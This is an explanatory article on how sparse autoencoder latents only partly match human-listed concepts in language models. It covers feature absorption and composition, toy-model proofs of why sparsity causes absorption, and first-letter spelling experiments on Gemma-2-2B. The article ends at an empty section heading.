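# Absorbed and composed latents as partial matches in measuring concept coverage

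## Concept lists, latents and partial matches

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to represent the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each part, or latent, corresponds to something a person could name, such as text in Arabic script, a word that begins with S, or the colour blue. One way to test this is to list concepts in advance, collect labelled examples of each, and count how many concepts have a latent of their own. That share is the dictionary's concept coverage. Counting is easy when a latent fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. But many latents fire on only some examples of a concept, so the coverage figure depends on how researchers count these partial matches.

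### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The individual entries, or neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, with directions that overlap slightly.

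Researchers use SAEs to recover those directions. Given an activation vector $a$, an SAE computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The upper equation is the encoder. It computes one number $f_i$ for each latent by multiplying the activation by a row of weights and adding a bias, and then $\sigma$ (typically a function that turns negative numbers into zero) sets most of the results to zero. A latent is active, or "fires", when its $f_i$ is above zero. The lower equation is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's $f_i$, plus a constant.

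In the standard design, training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up all the activations and so penalises firing; a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

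A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, and its L0 is the average number active per input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) had roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at an L0 of 20 to 200. Sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability, however. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly without teaching us anything about the model.

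In these equations, the encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. This matters for partial matches because the two need not correspond to the same concept. A latent can fire only on the word "short" but add both the direction for "short" and the direction for "starts with S". Someone reading the texts that activate this latent will label it "short", which correctly describes the encoder but leaves out part of what the decoder adds.

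Many papers use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE learns, which adds to the confusion. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a ground-truth concept that the model operates on, and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode one. This distinction allows for the possibility that the model has a feature for which the SAE has no clean latent.

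### Checking a list against a dictionary

People choose the list of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues draw 35 yes-or-no concepts from five datasets, including the profession described in a biography, the sentiment of a product review and the programming language of a source file. Another list uses the first letters of words, because those labels are easy to produce and rarely disputable.

Negative examples need to be chosen carefully. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of searching for an "is a politician" neuron. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will be mistaken for a politician neuron. The same will happen with a neuron that responds to political content in general if every example is a person's name.

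A researcher with labelled cases can treat each latent as a yes-or-no classifier. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They count any activation above zero as firing and compare the firings with human annotations. In the simplest version of their method, they assign each concept the one latent with the best F1 score.

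F1 comes from a table of hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens begin with S, and that a latent fires on 80 of them and on 10 other tokens:

| | Latent fires | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Token begins with S | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) |
| Token does not begin with S | 10 (false alarms) | 890 |

Precision is the share of firings that are right, 80/90 or about 0.89. Recall is the share of S-words that the latent catches, 80/100 or 0.80. F1 combines them as

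$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives about 0.84. Plain accuracy would be 97 percent, but accuracy is a poor guide for rare concepts: a latent that never fired at all would score 90 percent here.

Gurnee and colleagues note that high precision with low recall may mean that a unit represents something narrower than the listed concept, such as French nouns when the list has "French". Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit represents something broader or mixes unrelated things. The balance also varies with L0. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in first-letter experiments that SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high-precision, low-recall latents, and SAEs with a high L0 the reverse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reproduced this trade-off in *SynthSAEBench* using artificial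 activations built from 16,384 known features, so labelling errors cannot explain it there.

A miss can occur because the model does not represent the concept on that token, the SAE lost it, or another latent carries it. To rule out the first cause, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) fitted to the model's activations using the labels. If the probe correctly classifies "short" as an S-word, the activation contained that information before the SAE processed it. The probe's weights also form a direction that estimates where the concept lies in the model. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information.

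A k-sparse probe is the same kind of classifier, restricted to at most $k$ units. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method for neurons, and others have since applied it to latents. Trying every group of $k$ latents would take far too long, so researchers rank the latents by some quick measure, keep the top $k$ and fit a new probe to those alone. SAEBench ranks latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples. With $k=1$, the probe tests whether a single latent is enough to detect the concept. Higher values allow for a concept that several latents share. The latent, or small set of latents, that performs best is the concept's main latent.

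In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six common measures of SAE quality and found that a version of k-sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. Repeated runs on the same SAE gave nearly identical results, but the measure did not reliably distinguish close variants of one SAE design, so small differences in score deserve little weight.

### Two ways to match in part

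Absorption requires a parent concept A and a child concept B, where every case of B is also a case of A. For example, "short" implies "starts with S", and "golden retriever" implies "dog". In a dictionary with one clean latent per concept, both latents would fire on B. Under absorption, A's latent fires only on cases of A that are not B. B's latent fires on B and adds both directions to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction still contains A. The sparsity term in the loss rewards this because only one latent fires on B instead of two.

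In composition, a single latent fires on "A and B" together, where neither concept implies the other, such as a colour and a shape. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that two fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so that only one fires. The larger dictionary gives a sparser code but has no latent for "blue".

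| Input | One latent per concept | With a partial match |
|---|---|---|
| the word "sand" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| the word "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only (absorption) |
| the word "tall" | neither | neither |
| a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" (composition) |
| a blue circle | "blue" and "circle" | "blue circle" (composition) |

Researchers observed absorption-type gaps before the phenomenon had a name. Bricken and colleagues studied a seemingly convincing latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. Yet in a random sample, the latent did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired there instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning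 Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a similar gap in a latent for female words, which stopped firing on the name "Lily" in a dictionary that had a separate latent for "Lily".

Absorption requires the child's latent to supply the parent's direction through its decoder vector, so the firing pattern alone does not establish it. A latent may instead miss "short" because its threshold is too high. If no other latent makes up the loss, the SAE has dropped the information.

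Feature splitting is a separate phenomenon in which several narrower latents jointly cover a broad concept. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Such latents remain easy to find because each follows a rule that a person can state and covers a sizeable share of the cases.

The k-sparse probe detects this kind of division. Chanin and colleagues count a split when allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, and then treat all the pieces as main latents. The same threshold can miss absorption. Suppose "short" is one of the 20 misses in the example above. Adding the "short" latent turns that miss into a hit and raises F1 from about 0.842 to 0.848, a gain that would be easy to mistake for noise.

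Composition resembles splitting more than the definitions suggest. If we consider only the concept "blue", the latents "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" look like a split by shape, and together they activate on every blue object. But in composition "square" has no latent of its own either, so detecting every square requires combining the square latents for all three colours.

The two kinds of partial match can therefore get very different scores from the same rule. A "starts with S" latent that misses 5 percent of S-words and has no false alarms reaches an F1 of 0.97, and most researchers would count the concept as covered. If the three shapes are equally common, a "blue square" latent has perfect precision for "blue" but a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.5 and the concept probably fails. Both dictionaries contain the information, but F1 applied to one latent at a time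 does not measure what the other latents hold. Other scoring rules divide the credit differently.

The list itself may also contain concepts that the model doesn't represent as single concepts. Chanin suggests that a human concept such as "is the letter L" might exist in a model only as "capital L or lower-case l", in which case no single latent should match it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both concepts and latents as sets of inputs and measure how well the sets overlap. They examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and for each first letter took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent's set came close to the letter's in only 5 percent of the SAE-letter pairs. Most of the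 latents were too broad; the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

If close matches are that rare, even for a concept as simple as a first letter, a coverage figure depends largely on how we count inexact matches. When the best latent for a concept skips some of its cases, or fires only when a second concept is also present, we have to decide whether to count the concept as present in the dictionary, absent from it, or partly present.

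## Why sparsity makes a general latent skip specific cases

In a language model, features overlap, the dictionary may have too few latents for all of them, and nobody has a complete list of the true features to check the result against. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data without any of these difficulties and still found absorption, so absorption, such as a "starts with S" latent failing to activate on "short", can occur without them.

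### A toy model with four features

The toy model has four features, represented by random, mutually orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each training input contains a random subset of the features and is the sum of their vectors, each at strength 1. Feature 0 is present in 25 percent of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 are each present in 5 percent. The SAE has four latents, enough for one per feature, and trains on 100 million inputs with the standard L1 penalty.

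When the four features occur independently, the SAE recovers all of them. Each latent's encoder responds to a single feature, and its decoder adds that same feature to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, so that feature 1 still occurs in 5 percent of inputs but only when feature 0 is also present, just as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". After training on this data, the latent for feature 0 fires when feature 0 appears alone, but not when feature 1 appears with it. Its decoder direction is still exactly feature 0, but its encoder now has a negative weight on feature 1. The encoder of the latent for feature 1 still detects feature 1 alone, but its decoder adds features 0 and 1 together. The latents for features 2 and 3 still match their features as well as before.

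Only the pattern of co-occurrence differed between the two runs, so neither a shortage of latents nor overlapping directions can explain the result. A shortage of latents causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and a child. The latent mixed some of the child's direction into both its encoder and decoder, about a quarter as strongly as the parent's. They call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction term of the loss. Hedging does not make the latent skip the child; if anything, the latent fires more strongly when the child is present. Once the SAE also has a latent for the child, the parent latent's encoder can acquire a negative weight on the child. Wider SAEs therefore tend to show less hedging and more absorption.

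### The proof, case by case

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. Let $u$ be the parent's direction and $v$ the child's, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. The parent appears alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$. The child never appears alone. The proof considers a family of SAEs that differ only in the strength of absorption, $d$, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

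| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $u - d\,v$ | $u$ |
| Child's latent | $v$ | $v + d\,u$ |

There are no bias terms. Three kinds of input are possible.

If the parent appears alone, the activation is $u$. The parent's latent computes $(u - d\,v)\cdot u = 1$, because $u \cdot u = 1$ and $u \cdot v = 0$. The child's latent computes $v \cdot u = 0$, so the reconstruction is exactly $u$.

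If both are present, the activation is $u + v$. The parent's latent computes $(u - d\,v)\cdot(u + v) = 1 - d$, and the child's latent computes 1. Adding up the decoder directions gives

$$(1-d)\,u + (v + d\,u) = u + v$$

which is exact again. As $d$ grows, the parent's latent supplies less of the parent's direction, and the child's latent makes up precisely the difference.

If neither is present, both latents output zero and so does the decoder.

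The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $d$, and only the sparsity term can distinguish one value from another. The activations add up to $2 - d$ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - d) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $d$ rises, at a rate of $p_{11}$. In the toy model, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20:

| | $d = 0$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 1$ |
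|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent, parent alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent's latent, both present | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Child's latent, both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average sparsity cost | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Recall of the parent's latent | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The proof has no threshold below which absorption stops paying. Any positive sparsity penalty is enough, however small, provided that the child sometimes occurs.

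Recall changes less smoothly than the sparsity penalty. If we count any activation above zero as firing, recall stays at 100 percent until $d$ reaches 1, then drops by the child's entire share of the parent's cases. The latent's F1 is still 0.89 at that point, but recall falls further if a wider dictionary has latents for many children. Ten absorbed children that each account for 5 percent of the parent's cases would cut recall in half.

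In the proof, the child's decoder direction, $v + d\,u$, has length $\sqrt{1+d^2}$, which grows from 1 to 1.41 as absorption increases. Many SAE training methods instead hold every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise an SAE could reduce its L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by doubling a decoder direction and halving the corresponding activation. Some of the reduction in the proof might therefore come from the longer vector and not from absorption.

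We can check this by fixing the length. The child's latent must now fire at $\sqrt{1+d^2}$ instead of 1 to add the same amount, so the cost when both features are present is

$$(1-d) + \sqrt{1+d^2}$$

This cost is 2 at $d = 0$, 1.62 at $d = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $d = 1$. It always falls as $d$ increases, because its slope, $-1 + d/\sqrt{1+d^2}$, is negative. At the toy model's frequencies, full absorption reduces the average cost from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25. About two fifths of the original saving came from the longer decoder vector, and the rest remains.

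Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove the same for features of any strength. If the parent has strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, separate latents cost $z_1 + z_2$, while absorption costs

$$(1-d)\,z_1 + \sqrt{(d\,z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

which is always less when $d$ is above zero. The reason is geometric: the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two of its sides laid end to end. Jin and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that sparsity penalties apply to one input at a time. Nothing in the cost of a single input depends on whether the SAE used the same latent for the same feature elsewhere.

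The diagonal is shorter for any two features that occur together, whether or not one implies the other. Under a strict hierarchy, absorption also doesn't harm the reconstruction, because the child feature never appears without its parent. If it did, its latent would add some of the parent's direction where the parent was absent, making the reconstruction worse.

The argument also depends on a latent's encoder and decoder being free to differ, which is why some researchers have tried forcing them to share weights. It compares solutions only along a single path from $d=0$ to $d=1$, so it does not prove that no better solution exists elsewhere or that training will follow the path. The toy experiment provides evidence for both claims in the case of four features.

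### When the parent's latent only weakens

The toy features are either absent or present at exactly strength 1, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary, its latent often fired weakly on the child instead of going silent. They call this partial absorption. It also occurred when they kept all strengths at 1 but relaxed the hierarchy, so that 95 percent of the child's appearances were with the parent and 5 percent were without it. Some sample inputs from the two experiments:

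| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes appears alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

Chanin and colleagues explain the first result by noting that an absorbing latent adds the parent and the child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot add more of one when only that one is stronger. The parent's latent can correct for this by firing weakly, and the total sparsity penalty is still lower than with two clean latents.

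The numbers fit this explanation closely. If decoder directions have length 1, a child's latent that fires at 1.27 and supplies 1.00 of the child must also supply about 0.78 of the parent. That leaves 0.22 for the parent's own latent when the parent's strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much of the parent. Latents cannot fire negatively to remove the excess, so the parent's latent stays at zero. With both features at full strength, the activations add up to 1.49, between the 1.41 of full absorption and the 2 of separate latents.

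Absorption is limited when the child can appear without the parent. In a similar calculation for this case, the child's latent supplies only about 0.3 of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplies the other 0.67. When the child appears alone, its latent still adds about 0.3 of the absent parent's direction, and stronger absorption would increase this error.

We can add this case to the original proof. Suppose the child appears alone with probability $p_{01}$. The squared error on those inputs is $d^2$, so the part of the loss that depends on $d$ becomes

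$$p_{01}\,d^2 - \lambda\,p_{11}\,d$$

which is lowest at $d = \lambda p_{11} / (2p_{01})$, or at 1 if this exceeds 1. A heavier sparsity penalty thus increases absorption, and more frequent solo appearances by the child reduce it. The formula inherits the proof's simplifications, including the unrestricted decoder length, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

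Partial absorption makes recall depend on the threshold we choose for firing. An activation of 0.22 is a hit if the threshold is zero, but a miss if the threshold is half the latent's usual activation.

Real absorbing latents depart much further from a strict hierarchy than the 95 percent case does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues identified 7,067 absorbing latents in their first-letter study of Gemma-2-2B. About half of the tokens on which these latents fired did not begin with the relevant letter. One latent absorbed "starts with S" on tokens such as "stasis", but it responded to the letters "st" anywhere, so it also fired on "isStatic" and "RestController".

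According to the formula above, so many exceptions should keep absorption weak. It may persist because the model's activation for "isStatic" also contains some of the "S" direction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the broad letter latents in these SAEs fired especially often on tokens whose second letter matched. If so, "starts with S" is our label for a broader feature in the model, and the exceptions to the hierarchy are partly due to that label. But nobody has tested this directly, and the toy model does not settle it.

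### Sparsity without an L1 penalty

TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input and have no L1 term. Absorption is still useful in these SAEs because it frees one of the $k$ places for a latent that can reconstruct something else, as Jin and colleagues point out.

An L1 penalty falls with every small increase in $d$. Under a fixed budget of active latents, a parent latent uses one slot however weakly it fires, so it frees that slot only when it stops firing.

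Chanin and colleagues tested a variant called BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a whole batch, so $k$ is the average number of latents used per input. The toy model for this test had 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present in 40 percent of inputs, the child in 60 percent of those, and each of the other ten features in 15 percent of all inputs. With $k=2$, the parent's encoder again had a negative weight on the child, and the child's decoder again included the parent.

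In this experiment, an average of 2.14 features were present per input (0.40 for the parent, 0.24 for the child and 1.50 for the rest), slightly more than the two active latents allowed. Full absorption saves one latent on 24 percent of inputs, which lowers the average number needed to 1.90, within the budget. The experiment therefore shows that absorption does not require an L1 term, but it does not show that a TopK SAE would absorb if it were allowed more latents than it needed.

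Evidence from Gemma-2-2B suggests that the budget of active latents strongly affects how often a general latent skips specific cases. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how often a letter's main latent fired when a more specific latent for that letter did, and found 41 percent with 40 active latents per token and 91 percent with 160. But a larger budget is not a simple fix, because with 640 active latents, a letter's main latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

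They also looked at the tokens on which a specific latent fired and the main latent did not. A TopK SAE scores every latent and keeps only the $k$ highest. With $k=20$, the main latent's score was above zero on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. Its encoder had usually detected something, but other latents scored higher. When $k$ was 80 or more, the main latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger $k$ would not usually have made it fire.

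Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a sparsity penalty. Their loss contains only reconstruction error, and the activation function produces the sparsity. They study partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss, so training may get stuck. They prove that if an encoder can give each parent concept one latent that fires for all its subtypes, an encoder can also split off a subtype. In their example, the parent "dog" consists of four breeds, and the split gives one latent for Border Collies and another for the remaining three breeds. They connect such patterns to partial minima.

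This theorem covers only which latents fire. It describes a gap in the parent's latent, but does not establish that the Border Collie latent compensates by carrying the "dog" direction, which is part of the definition of absorption. The two theories also have different implications for optimisation. Better optimisation could remove absorption if it happens because training gets stuck, but will produce more of it if absorption lowers the loss, as in the L1 proof. The four-feature experiment favours the L1 account, because the absorbed solution reconstructs the data just as well as the clean one and has a lower sparsity penalty.

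It is less clear what happens when many features are active at once. The four-feature model averages only 0.4 active features per input. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes experiments with about eight, using an ordinary L1 SAE and, again, data where a child implies its parent. The results differ from the earlier findings on absorption. The paper lists the greater density as one possible explanation, along with the lack of common training aids, such as restarting latents that never fire, and a strict standard for recovery (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between a latent and a feature). The inequality for a parent and child still holds in denser data, but it may not determine which solution training reaches when many features compete for the same latents.

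### HiPACE and a different meaning of absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for the sparsity penalty at which absorption begins. However, they use "absorption" to mean that concepts such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction and lose their separate latents, which differs from the sense used here.

Their model starts with a parent direction $u$ and gives each child an additional direction $r_i$ of its own, all orthogonal and of length 1. The complete direction for child $i$ is $u + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. Each child is present or absent independently. If $k$ children are present (here $k$ has nothing to do with the budget of a TopK SAE), the activation is

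$$a = k\,u + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{present}} r_i$$

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a charge of $\lambda$ for each active latent, regardless of how strongly it fires. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compare two dictionaries. If every child has a latent, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$. If there is only a latent for the parent, the SAE pays $\lambda$ once but loses everything distinctive about the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

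$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 with separate latents and 1.05 with a shared one. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the shared latent has the lower loss, 1.15 compared with 1.20.

This threshold does not predict when a "starts with S" latent will skip "short". If we treat individual words as the children, only one is present on any token, so $k = 1$ and the formula has no finite value. The shared latent then saves nothing and only adds error. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict the kind of skipping that Chanin and colleagues measure.

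HiPACE and Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" in ways that are, in one respect, nearly opposite. When every child has a latent in the HiPACE model, each child's decoder direction, $u + \alpha r_i$, already includes the parent, and the parent has no latent of its own. This resembles absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, carried to the point where the children have taken over all of the parent's cases, but in HiPACE it is the alternative to absorption. The two uses also differ in which concepts are hard to find. A collapse into "fruit" leaves the parent easy to find but the children missing, whereas under absorption in the sense used here, the children are easy to find and the parent's latent fails to fire on some of its cases.

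In the artificial setting, the formula's predicted switching point was never off by more than 5.3 percent across 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. But this check compares the same two quantities as the theorem, so it mainly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on such data switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The four failures all involved families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinctive parts.

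The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues committed in advance to a test on 50 families of words in Pythia-160m, a small open model. For each family, they estimated the threshold and measured how often its members shared the same strongest latent. They expected a correlation of -0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They then developed a measure that compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children. This gave correlations of -0.68 and -0.93 at two layers, and -0.61 and -0.91 when they applied it unchanged to new families.

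The replication on new families is good evidence that the dictionary reflects real semantic groups. It is weaker evidence for the threshold, because the estimate uses family size instead of the number of children present. In another experiment, adding the parent's direction to the model's activations changed its output by the same median amount as adding a child's direction, so the experiment could not distinguish the two. None of these tests counted the cases where a parent's latent fails to fire.

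## The false negatives found in first-letter spelling

In the toy model, Chanin and colleagues could identify every case a latent missed because they had created the features. To look for the same gaps in a language model, they needed a concept whose presence they could establish for any input, and few concepts allow this. If a "sarcasm" latent doesn't activate on a remark labelled sarcastic, the latent may have a gap or the label may be wrong. First letters have no borderline cases, and a short program can label every token in a model's vocabulary.

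Spelling is also a useful test case because every word has a first letter, so a latent for any particular word could absorb the concept of starting with that letter. The model can answer a question about a first letter with a single token, which lets researchers measure how much the answer changes when they switch off one latent. Chanin and colleagues released the study in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

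### The task and the latents

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues used the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents that reconstruct the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer of the model to the next.

Chanin and colleagues tested single tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt begins with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. They took the activation at the word "dog", where a "starts with D" latent should fire. They trained a probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens and tested the probes and the latents on the other 20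 percent.

Gemma-2-2B reliably named the first letter of both short and long tokens, although it became worse at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer. When a first-letter latent fails to activate, the model could therefore probably still identify the letter.

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at $k=1$ gave nearly identical results, so the scores below do not depend much on how they picked the latent.

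None of the SAEs matched the probes. Low-L0 SAEs missed many of the right words and high-L0 SAEs fired on many wrong ones, so average F1 was best at intermediate L0. However, the best L0 varied by letter. The latent for the rare letter Z did best at the lowest L0, while those for some other letters did best at around 30 to 50.

### The missing word "short"

Chanin and colleagues examined one latent closely to see whether low recall simply means that a latent responds weakly to hard cases. Latent 6510, from a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt containing several S-words, it fired on all of them except "short".

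The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it. But where latent 6510 did not fire on the word, the SAE had another active latent, number 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

Gemma Scope's SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent its own threshold. Latent 6510 did not fire on "short" because its encoder gave too low a value, as the parent's encoder did in the toy model. A higher score for latent 1085 could not have caused this, though it could have in a TopK SAE, where only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents stay active.

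The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. This is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, so latent 1085 might seem to have little to do with the letter S. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active. What a latent adds along the probe's direction depends on the product of the two numbers:

| | Similarity to the probe | Strength of firing (latent 6510 = 1) | Contribution to "starts with S" |
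|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 6510, on a typical S-word | about 0.6 | 1 | about 0.6 |
| Latent 1085, on "short" | 0.12 | about 5 | about 0.6 |

The reconstruction of "short" contains about as much of the S direction as the reconstructions of other S-words, but the S direction there comes from a different latent.

This calculation does not tell us whether the model uses that contribution to spell the word. Chanin and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and measuring the effect on the model's output. They first inserted the SAE into the model and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the output stayed the same until they switched something off. Their measure of the output was

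$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for the letter $l$, and $y$ is the correct letter. The measure $m$ is high when the correct letter's logit is well above the average logit of the other 25 letters. The ablation effect of a latent is the amount by which $m$ falls when the latent is turned off.

Switching off latent 1085 on "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400. The SAE had therefore kept the information, and had not spread it thinly across many latents.

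However, the model might have been using latent 1085 in another way. The latent identifies the word "short", and later layers could work out the first letter from the word's identity without using the S direction at all. In that case the latent would matter for spelling but would not have absorbed anything. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it. If $d$ is the decoder direction and $p$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, what remains is

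$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

When the ablation removed everything the latent contributes except the S component, the effect disappeared. A similarity of 0.12 means the S component makes up only about 1.4 percent of the decoder direction's squared length, so the model could lose nearly everything latent 1085 provides and still name the first letter.

The two ablations are stronger evidence than similarity alone because they connect the S component of this latent to the model's answer. They also show that the exception comes from the SAE. The model spells "short" much as it spells other S-words, using the same direction, but the SAE assigns that direction to a different latent on this word.

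### Latents that absorb a letter

Most absorbing latents in the study were roughly token-aligned, meaning they fire on variants of one token, as latent 1085 does. The team also found odder ones, including a latent that fired on "assistance" and more weakly on "help", and had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H". Since a latent's decoder direction is fixed, this latent must also add some of the "starts with A" direction on "help", which doesn't start with A. Other absorbing latents fired on several words with the same prefix, or on one token and then weakly on the tokens after it.

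Later work on the same task suggests such cases are not rare. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that absorbing latents in their SAEs mostly represented words or word stems, often together with translations. One covered "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", and another covered "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Latents like these group words by meaning, so one latent can cover words with different first letters.

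They also traced the misses of one "starts with S" latent in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents. It did not fire on 682 of the S-words in the test set. Other latents had absorbed the letter on 486 of them, and the "st" latent described earlier was responsible for 306. Counting the "st" latent as a second piece of a split "starts with S" concept would add many false positives along with the hits, because 44 percent of the tokens on which it fires do not begin with S.

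In wider dictionaries, absorption is spread across many more latents. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and 40 active per token, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents on average, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. To describe what a "starts with S" latent detects in such an SAE, we would need to list dozens of exceptions, most of which share only their first letter.

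### Why lists of examples do not reveal the gap

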